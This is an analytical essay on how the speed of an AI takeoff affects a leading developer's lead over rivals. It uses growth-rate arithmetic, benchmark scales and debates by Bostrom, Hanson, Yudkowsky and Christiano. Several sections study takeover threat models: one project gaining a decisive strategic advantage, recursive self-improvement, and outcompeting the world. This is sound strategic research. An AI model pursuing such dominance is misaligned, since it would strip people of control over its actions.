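# Whether a faster AI takeoff widens or narrows the leader's relative lead

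## What a lead is and three ways to measure it

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and governments increasingly see this as a contest between countries. People who study the competition disagree about how a sharp acceleration in AI progress would affect the leader's position. Some expect the leader to pull away, while others expect its rivals to catch up sooner. They disagree partly about facts, such as how easily one developer can copy another, and partly because a "lead" can be measured in different ways. Two people watching the same race can therefore both be right when one reports that the lead is shrinking and the other that it is growing.

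Suppose the leader, the actor with the highest capability, scores 20 on some scale, and the follower, the next most capable, scores 10. A year later the leader scores 60 and the follower 40. The lead has doubled from 10 units to 20 if we measure it as a difference, but it has shrunk from 2 to 1.5 if we measure it as a ratio.

The absolute gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The capability ratio, or relative lead, is the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The time lead is how long ago, in calendar time, the leader had the capability that the follower has now. It can't be calculated from the figures above alone, because it depends on when the leader passed 40. If that happened five months ago, the time lead is five months.

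The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses an example to show how these measures can differ. Two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every signpost exactly three seconds after the first.

Suppose each car starts from rest, gains 3 metres per second every second for ten seconds, and then holds its speed, with the second car starting three seconds after the first. Six seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 54 metres and the second car 13.5, so the gap is 40.5 metres and the ratio of their distances is 4. Three seconds later, the distances are 121.5 and 54 metres. The gap has grown to 67.5 metres and the ratio has fallen to 2.25, while the time lead is still three seconds. Once both cars reach a constant speed, the gap stays at 90 metres and the ratio falls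 slowly towards 1.

The car analogy works because the cars are identical and take the same road. A follower that copies the leader's discoveries has, in effect, a shorter road, and a leader that spends its winnings on a bigger engine no longer drives the same car. In either case, the time lead is a poor guide to how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position, because it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

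The question matters because it bears on whether one dominant actor or several near-equal ones emerge from the acceleration. In the extreme case, an actor has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (2014 definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the opposite expectation before arguing against it. On that view, AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing continuously, trading with one another and stealing from one another. Some rival is therefore always only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and coalitions form to restrain the front-runner. But "slightly less powerful" describes a gap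 or a ratio, and a rival only a few months behind can be more than slightly weaker. It is not obvious whether power depends on the ratio, the gap or the time lead.

### Two meanings of "faster"

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A faster takeoff covers the same range of capability in less time. Forecasters have chosen different start and end points. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports his estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post points out that progress can be continuous and still very fast.

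Takeoffs of the same length can have different shapes, and the shape matters a great deal for the lead. A rise in capability of about a thousandfold is ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year. The same rise could happen in two years in at least two ways.

A faster takeoff can mean a higher constant growth rate, with capability doubling about every ten weeks, or a growth rate that keeps rising. In the second case, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings fit into just under two years. Both takeoffs cover the same range in about two years, but at the halfway point capability has risen about 32-fold on the steady path and only twofold on the accelerating one.

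Suppose a leader and a follower are on these paths, and the leader has twice the follower's capability. If both switch on the same day from doubling every year to doubling every ten weeks, the leader keeps its twofold advantage, but its time lead shrinks from a year to ten weeks once the follower has had ten weeks at the new pace. If instead growth speeds up with each actor's own capability, the leader is already on a steeper part of the curve, and the ratio rises if the follower neither copies the leader nor gets outside help. Faster progress can therefore leave the relative lead unchanged or increase it, depending on whether both actors speed up at the same time or each speeds up with its own capability, so an argument about the lead needs to specify which.

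Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the American and British economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises. Forethought expects this to become possible once AI can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Forethought adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The example above, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would do so at two years, though any real process would reach a limit first.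 Saturating growth slows down as it nears a ceiling.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (grows 2-fold, then 3-, 4- and 5-fold) | Saturating (covers half the distance to a ceiling of 3 every year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 2.875 |

The first two rows alone are not enough to tell the columns apart, but by year 4 the columns give very different leads. A follower on the same path as the leader but exactly one year behind has the capability shown one row up. In year 4, the leader therefore has twice the follower's capability under exponential growth, five times as much under superexponential growth, and about 5% more under saturating growth.

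### Which scales allow a ratio

All of this assumes that capability comes in units that can be divided, which it often does not. A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same temperatures are about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04.

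Economic output has a true zero, since a country can produce nothing. So does effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, scaled up to account for better algorithms. If one developer has twice the effective compute of another, it has twice as much in any unit. But effective compute is an input, and doubling it does not necessarily make the resulting model twice as good at anything.

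Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI models, are more awkward. A score of 20% is double a score of 10%, but the ability behind it, which is what nearly everyone cares about, may not be double. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a school test: a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. When the leader is close to 100%, its score can hardly rise, and a follower's score will close in on it whatever is happening to their real abilities. A race that people track on nearly exhausted benchmarks will therefore look like saturating growth even if the models' abilities are not levelling off.

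The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, a statistical model that places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. As the forum essay writes it, the central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Only the difference C − D enters. Add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, and the equation predicts exactly the same scores as before, so no amount of test data can locate the zero. Epoch has to pick one. After fitting the model, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet,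 an older model from the company Anthropic, sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 sits at 150. Under an earlier convention GPT-5 had a score of 2.7.

In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against an earlier best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress at that pace. Changing the scale's zero or unit would not change this estimate, because the 5 and the 14 would change by the same factor. The ratio of the two scores is meaningless, because it depends on where the zero is set. It is about 1.03 here, but subtracting 160 from every score, which fits the test results equally well, makes it 14/9, or about 1.56.

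Subtracting scores published at different times can misstate the lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published while Astra still held first place, gave its score as 166 rather than 169. Epoch AI cautions that scores can shift because it fits all models and benchmarks together and refits them as new results arrive, which is probably what happened here. Comparing Fable's 174 with Astra's older 166 would give a lead of nearly seven months instead of four.

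The leader can also differ by subject. By Lee's breakdown, when Astra led overall, it had a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A pass mark can also hide a lead completely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

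Epoch AI intends equal intervals on its index to represent equal gains in capability, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve, on which going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, and other curves fit the data as well. The essay acknowledges that the choice of curve barely alters the broad picture. A greater concern in the essay is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If AI were accelerating while test designers produced harder benchmarks that each spanned a wider range of ability, the index could keep rising in a straight line. The statistical model can rule this out only by assuming that every benchmark follows a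 curve of the same shape, give or take a shift and a stretch, and the essay calls that assumption dubious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by contrast, lists detecting rapid accelerations among the method's uses. Both can be partly right, but a change of slope on the index is weaker evidence of a takeoff than it looks.

Another scale might give a ratio. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. Zero minutes is a true zero, so ratios of time horizons are meaningful. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, Fable's five-point lead would also be a lead of about two to one in task length. According to the essay, though, if capability were proportional to time horizon, the single step from Anthropic's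 Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would outweigh all earlier progress in AI put together. Few people would accept that, so treating a ratio of time horizons as a ratio of capability needs a separate argument.

The time lead depends much less on the choice of scale. Finding the date on which the leader had what the follower has now requires knowing only which of two models is better, and stretching or bending the scale doesn't change that order. The dates are harder to establish. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and by 17 November Epoch rated OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Fable was about four months ahead of the trend but only about a week ahead of its nearest rival. Even that week measures only the gap between releases. Developers keep stronger models in-house for months, so the time lead between two laboratories may be much longer than the one between their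 products, or the laboratory that released second may actually be ahead.

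## What a fixed time lead is worth as growth speeds up or slows down

The value of a time lead depends on how much progress the leader made during it. A lead of a few months is worth much more when capability doubles every few weeks than when it is barely rising. Suppose the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time s after the leader. A follower can shorten s by copying the leader's results instead of working them out again, but holding s fixed makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

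Write A(t) for the leader's capability at time t. The follower's capability is then A(t − s), and the capability ratio is

R(t) = A(t) / A(t − s)

Let g(t) be the leader's percentage growth rate at time t. The follower is now where the leader was a time s ago, so it grows at the rate the leader had then, g(t − s). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the logarithm of the ratio therefore changes at the rate

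d/dt ln R(t) = g(t) − g(t − s)

The ratio of leader to follower rises exactly when the leader is growing faster now than it was s ago, where s is the time lead. Suppose the lead is six months, and the leader grows by 8% this month but grew by 5% in the month six months ago. The follower, on the same path, grows by 5% this month, so the ratio rises by nearly 3%. If the leader's growth has instead dropped to 3%, the ratio falls by about 2%, even though both actors are improving and the time lead hasn't changed.

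Adding up these changes gives R = exp(ḡs), where ḡ is the leader's average growth rate over the most recent period of length s. A burst of progress that ended more than s ago no longer affects the ratio, because the follower has since gone through the same burst.

The absolute gap widens more easily than the ratio does. It grows whenever the leader adds more units of capability per month now than it did a time s ago. A leader that has doubled its capability adds twice as many units per month at the same percentage growth rate, so the gap often grows while the ratio stays constant or falls.

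### When the follower really does retrace the path

A fixed time lead arises naturally if each actor's growth depends only on its own capability and the same law governs both. Each then passes through the same levels at the same pace, so the delay between them never changes. In Forethought's example of hyperbolic growth, each country's output is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for all. The delay is constant because the reciprocal of output, 1/Y, falls by k every year in every country. If the leader's reciprocal starts at 1, the follower's starts at 8, and both fall by 0.1 a year, the follower needs 70 years to reach the leader's starting point and stays 70 years behind. Meanwhile, the leader's output grows from 8 times the follower's to 15 times after five years (reciprocals of 0.5 and 7.5) and 71 times after nine.

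The assumption of a fixed time lead fails when something speeds up both actors on the same date, such as a new tool that anyone can buy, because the lead then shrinks.

Measuring a lead in years can also mislead when the follower is small rather than late. Forethought notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy eight times as large as another is three doublings, or about 90 years, ahead. In Forethought's example, this is America's lead over Britain, but British technology is not 90 years old. Total output, like total computing power, depends on size as well as how advanced the technology is, and a small country can adopt a new technology on the same day as a large one.

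### Four growth curves

The table applies the rule to four standard curves. In the hyperbolic case, T is the date when the formula reaches infinity and k sets how steeply it climbs. In the logistic case, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date when the leader reaches half the ceiling.

| Curve | Leader's capability | Growth rate | Capability ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
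| Exponential | A₀ · exp(gt) | g, constant | exp(gs), constant | A(t) · (1 − exp(−gs)), grows at rate g |
| Hyperbolic | C/(T − t)^k | k/(T − t), rising | ((T − t + s)/(T − t))^k, grows without bound | C/(T − t)^k − C/(T − t + s)^k, grows without bound |
| Power law | c · t^n | n/t, falling | (t/(t − s))^n, falls towards 1 | c · t^n − c · (t − s)^n, grows if n is above 1 |
| Logistic | K/(1 + exp(−r(t − m))) | r(1 − A/K), falling | (1 + exp(−r(t − s − m)))/(1 + exp(−r(t − m))), falls from exp(rs) to 1 | rises to K · tanh(rs/4), then falls to 0 |

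Under exponential growth, a fixed time lead keeps the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's constant, because both grow at the same percentage rate. The absolute gap between them also grows at that rate.

On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate keeps rising, and so does the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. With k = 1 and a six-month lead, the leader has 1.25 times the follower's capability two years before T. The ratio is 1.5 with a year to go, 2 with six months, 7 with one month and 27 with one week. The absolute gap grows even faster. Between six months and one month before T, the leader's capability rises sixfold and the gap about tenfold. A real process slows down before it reaches T, and the follower then starts to catch up. Whether AI research follows this kind of curve is disputed.

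The power law is the case most likely to confuse, because with n above 1 it is accelerating growth in the everyday sense. The two cars pulling away on the motorway followed a power law with n = 2. They covered more metres in each second than in the last, but the percentage growth in distance kept falling, and the ratio fell with it. For a six-month lead and n = 2, the ratio is 4 one year after the leader starts and 1.23 after five years, while the gap grows more than sixfold. (With n = 1 the gap is constant, and with n below 1 it shrinks too.)

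Under logistic growth the ratio falls from the beginning, though at first so slowly that growth looks exponential. Suppose capability initially doubles every six months and the lead is again six months. The ratio starts at about 2, then falls to 1.5 when the leader reaches half the ceiling and 1.1 when the leader reaches 90%. The absolute gap in capability peaks at about 17% of the ceiling, when the leader is a little past the halfway mark and the follower a little short of it, and then shrinks toward zero.

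### Shorter doubling times

If capability grows exponentially with a doubling time d, a leader who is ahead by time s has 2^(s/d) times the follower's capability. A six-month lead is therefore a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, 4 if every three months, and 64 if every month. Halving the doubling time squares this ratio.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and both actors double every six months until they reach some threshold, such as AI that can do most research work, and every month after that. When the leader crosses the threshold, the ratio between them is 2. Over the next six months, which is the length of the lead, the leader doubles six times and the follower only once, so the ratio climbs to about 11 at the halfway point and 64 at the end. Then the follower crosses the threshold as well, and the ratio stops rising.

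The ratio shrinks again when growth slows. If the leader later drops back to one doubling every six months, the follower still has six months of monthly doublings to go, which bring the ratio back to 2. The ratio therefore stays above 2 only until the follower finishes its own period of fast growth. The growth curves don't show whether the leader can do something irreversible before then.

A gradual speed-up has the same result. The economics blog ChatGDP models rich economies that automate a growing share of their work over 15 years, until they grow by 18% a year. Poor economies get the same boost to growth ten years later. While the boost is still rising, rich economies get a larger one than poor economies at any given time, so incomes diverge. ChatGDP estimates that after 25 years, average incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

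The general rule gives the same figure. If ordinary growth is about 2% a year, the full boost is about 16 percentage points, and ten years of it multiplies income by exp(1.6), or about five. ChatGDP's guess of 15 years for the length of the transition is the middle of a range from about 5, if the whole economy moved at the speed of software, to about 30, if it moved at the speed of past technologies. Any of these lengths gives the same fivefold loss once both groups have completed the transition, provided that the delay and the final growth rate stay the same. In this model, a faster takeoff makes incomes diverge sooner, but it increases the final ratio only if it ends in faster growth.

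Assuming a fixed delay may make the follower's position look better than it is. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of ChatGDP's post, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, so they were not simply adopting them late. ChatGDP concedes that the assumption is "probably too optimistic". If the follower's growth levels off at 16% a year while the leader's stays at 18%, the ratio of leader to follower keeps rising by nearly 2% a year instead of settling.

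### What six months is worth at the current pace

METR's time horizon, measured in task length, can be used to calculate roughly what a time lead is worth to an AI developer. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A logistic curve fits poorly because METR had seen no slowdown. If growth had stayed exponential at one rate, a fixed time lead would have given the same relative lead throughout.

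But the doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update showed a doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best models managing tasks of about a working week. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimated that overall capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

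Assume a lead of six months. This is a round number for the sake of the example, not a measurement of any developer's lead.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Ratio for an assumed six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 1.8 |
| 185 days (2024) | 2.0 |
| 135 days (2025, to August) | 2.6 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 3.2 |

At the latest pace, when the leader can do 40-hour tasks, the follower would be able to do tasks of about 13 hours. If the assumed lead were three months instead, the leader's tasks would be 1.8 times as long as the follower's, and if it were a full year, they would be 10 times as long.

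METR's doubling time is more reliable than its horizons, and the doubling time matters more here because an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the last ratio in the table between about 2.9 and 3.6. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

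The same threefold ratio in task length can also reflect different gaps in ability at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Two models with horizons of 8 and 25 minutes could have been nearly equal in ability.

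All of this applies to tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports much slower progress on work that calls for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. If Faisal is right, the same six-month lead amounts to a smaller ratio on that work.

### If everything speeds up, including copying

The jump from 2 to 64 depends on the lead staying at six months while progress speeds up sixfold. There is a simple argument that the lead in months is the wrong thing to hold fixed.

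If every process in the race ran ten times faster, including experiments, training runs, hiring, chip production, espionage and copying, the same history would play out at ten times the speed. Whenever the leader reached a given level, the follower would be exactly where it would have been in the slow version. For example, a six-month doubling time and a six-month lead would both shrink to 18 days, so the leader's level would still be twice the follower's. More generally, if the leader's original path is A(t) and the follower trails it by a time s, the leader's new path is B(t) = A(10t) and the follower's is A(10t − s) = B(t − s/10), so the time lead falls from s to s/10. The ratio at each stage also stays the same when the follower copies the leader instead of retracing its path, as long as copying speeds up by the same factor as everything else.

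So speed alone doesn't change the relative lead. A faster takeoff changes it only if some processes don't speed up, and anyone who forecasts that the leader will pull away has to identify at least one of them.

ChatGDP's model allows both possibilities. A machine takes over a task once it is cheaper than a worker, and a poor country lags because machines cost more there relative to wages. The delay is the time it takes machine costs to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to cancel that disadvantage. If the disadvantage is tenfold and costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. If costs halve every year, it is a little over three. Falling machine costs also drive automation in rich economies, so on this formula a faster takeoff shortens the delay proportionally, as the rescaling argument requires.

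ChatGDP, however, bases its central figure of ten years mainly on history, and the historical evidence is mixed. It cites work by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than before; the internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology after adopting it has been widening. Power supply, factories, logistics and regulation have always changed more slowly than software. AI might shorten some of these delays, for instance by doing the work of chemical engineers that a Nigerian plant can't find, though ChatGDP doubts that this would outweigh the other obstacles.

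Faster progress can widen the leader's relative lead substantially even if only a small part of the lag can't be shortened. Suppose capability doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind, so the leader is ahead by a ratio of 2. Five months of that lag are research, which AI can accelerate, and one month is waiting for a leak, a chip delivery or an approval, which it can't. If progress becomes ten times faster, the research takes half a month, the waiting still takes one month, and the doubling time falls to 18 days. The new lag of a month and a half contains two and a half doublings, so the ratio rises to about 5.7. It would have stayed at 2 if the whole lag had shrunk tenfold, and risen to 1,024 if the lag had remained six months.

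Slow processes can hurt the leader as well. New data centres take years to build, so in a takeoff lasting months each actor is limited to roughly the chips it started with. A follower can't catch up by building more, but the leader also can't use any large order that hasn't arrived. Slow human decisions can also reduce the lead. At the old pace, a leader that is six months ahead and pauses for a month to check whether its system is safe keeps five months of its lead, and its ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. If everything except that decision runs six times faster, the lead is only one month long, and the same pause uses up all of it.

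## The argument that a fast takeoff would end before rivals catch up

The best-known argument that the leader would pull far ahead assumes that rivals' lag time does not shrink when progress speeds up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares how far apart rival projects start their takeoffs with how long a takeoff lasts. If the gap is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes its takeoff before any rival starts one.

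Bostrom puts the usual gap between the leading project and its nearest rival at a few months to a few years. A takeoff of hours, days or weeks would almost certainly finish within that gap. A takeoff of decades would not, so many projects could go through it together without any getting far enough ahead to dominate. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thinks either outcome is possible. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, notes that few people expect one project to dictate the future, often because they doubt that a project could outgrow the world in under a month. People who doubt this disagree with Bostrom about how long a takeoff might last, but they could still accept his account of what would follow from a takeoff of a given length.

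### How far apart rivals have been

Bostrom's main evidence is six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | Approximate gap between the two countries, in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

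The mean gap is nearly 26 months, but three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. Bostrom warns that the figures depend on what counts as an equivalent achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953 and one that drew most of its power from fusion in 1955. Counting the earlier test cuts the gap from 36 months to about nine. All six races were also between the same two governments, so they are weak evidence about companies that hire each other's staff.

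Mathematical ideas may be a closer match for AI, since nobody has to build a factory to use them. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978, again a gap of a few years, though the British had kept their work secret.

Technological gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed over the long run. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and no modern technology has stayed in one country for nearly that long. Bostrom still expects some minimum gap, because some projects will have better staff or luckier ideas, and even a rival that watches the leader closely may need months to switch to a better method. Larks, a commenter on KatjaGrace's guide, doubts this, arguing that a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. Another commenter, DanielFilan,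 replies that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

### The odds of finishing alone

Let G be the gap between the leader's start and the nearest rival's, and T the length of the takeoff. The leader finishes alone if G is greater than T. Suppose the rival is equally likely to start in any given month, however long it has already taken. Gaps then follow an exponential distribution, and if their mean is m, the chance that the leader finishes alone is

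P(G > T) = exp(−T/m)

| Length of takeoff | Mean gap of 6 months | Mean gap of 26 months | Bostrom's six gaps that are longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 96% | 5 of 6 |
| 6 months | 37% | 79% | 3 of 6 |
| 24 months | 2% | 40% | 3 of 6 |

The six-month mean is an assumption, and the last column shows that the exponential curve fits Bostrom's cases only roughly. The mean also has to be the average gap to the nearest rival. If three rivals are each six months behind on average, independently of one another, the nearest is only two months behind on average, and the leader's chance of completing a one-month takeoff alone drops from 85% to 61%. Bostrom points out that extra rivals narrow the gap much more slowly if finishing dates follow a bell curve, and he expects no more than a handful of serious competitors.

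Nobody knows the takeoff's length, T, and averaging its possible values before applying the formula gives the wrong answer. Someone who thinks a one-month and a 24-month takeoff are equally likely should average the leader's chances in the two cases, which gives 43%. Applying the formula to the average length, 12.5 months, would give 12%.

The leader's chance of finishing alone also depends heavily on when the takeoff is said to start. Davidson, in his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts it when AI can do only a fifth of human work. His median length is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. At the median length and a six-month mean gap, the leader has a 0.2% chance of finishing alone. Bostrom starts the takeoff later, at human-level AI. Davidson puts the time from there to superintelligence, meaning AI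 far better than people at nearly everything, at under a year, which raises the leader's chance to at least 14%.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the takeoff's length, T, to the mean gap, m. If the takeoff shrinks from 24 months to one and the mean gap shrinks in proportion, from six months to about a week, the chance stays at 2%. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if the gap was set before the takeoff, when progress was slower.

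### When the takeoffs overlap

Bostrom thinks the leader can stay well ahead even if a rival starts its takeoff before the leader finishes. He imagines a takeoff that lasts a year and a lead of six months. The first nine months take the AI from the human level to what he calls the crossover, after which the AI's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. The last three months take it to strong superintelligence. The follower starts in month 6 and won't reach the crossover until month 15, so its system still depends mainly on human researchers when the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12.

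In this example, if the lead is more than three months, the follower has not reached the crossover when the leader finishes. With a mean lead of six months, the chance of a lead longer than three months is 61%, while the chance of one longer than the whole year is 14%. The length of the final, fastest stretch therefore matters more here than the length of the whole takeoff.

KatjaGrace draws a different conclusion from the first nine months. If most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the leader. That makes it harder for a leader to reach the crossover with a long lead, but it doesn't help a follower who is already behind when the leader gets there.

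### Can one project take off by itself?

Both durations assume that a takeoff happens inside a project. The economist Robin Hanson disputed that assumption in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson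 thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He also says the best competitor outperforms the second best by more when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. The gap is smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards or they buy from one another. He says farming and industry produced far less inequality between competitors than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

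Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thinks recursivity and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins explain why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools didn't change their designers' brains, whereas an AI could redesign the mind doing the designing. Hanson replied that an AI able to change itself would not necessarily know which changes to make, and that he saw no reason why AIs should build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

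This argument depends largely on how large a single discovery can be. Hanson rejects the scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead (Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In a passage that KatjaGrace quotes, he says that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. *Foom & Doom 1* takes the opposite view of a future kind of AI that would replace today's language models. It estimates that getting this AI from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions for the same progress. Three hundred people could do 30 person-years of work in a little over five weeks. A rival with as many researchers could do the same once it knew what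 to work on, so a takeoff that requires so little research gives a long lead only if the idea stays secret.

The record since 2008 is mixed. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, one commenter counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, since Hanson would have expected them to reuse one another's parts. The same commenter counts it in Hanson's favour that the most useful systems had learned largely by imitating people. Many developers can use human writing, so learning from it doesn't obviously favour one project.

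Hanson's argument depends on improvements being mostly small and spreading quickly compared with the length of the takeoff. The whole economy would then speed up together, and no project would take off alone. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the improvements inside one project outweighing everything its rivals invent and share.

### Weaker systems come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) disputes Bostrom's picture of the world in which takeoff begins. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. AI a little short of incredibly intelligent would already bring almost the same growth and military power as incredibly intelligent AI. By the time the leader reaches human-level AI, its rivals would have systems nearly as good.

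In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The definition also doesn't specify how that growth is divided among companies. One company could account for most of a four-year doubling, so a slow takeoff in this sense does not guarantee several near-equal rivals.

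The duration argument depends on whether the followers also get the weaker systems. If these systems make everyone's research six times faster before the takeoff starts, a mean gap of six months shrinks to one month. The leader's chance of completing a one-month takeoff alone then falls from 85% to 37%.

In a guest note for KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano argues that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to rise about 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objects that it might be enough to dominate the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano answers that a company that had grown rich through AI would be more likely to have its property seized than to seize everyone else's. He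 agrees with Bostrom, though, that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

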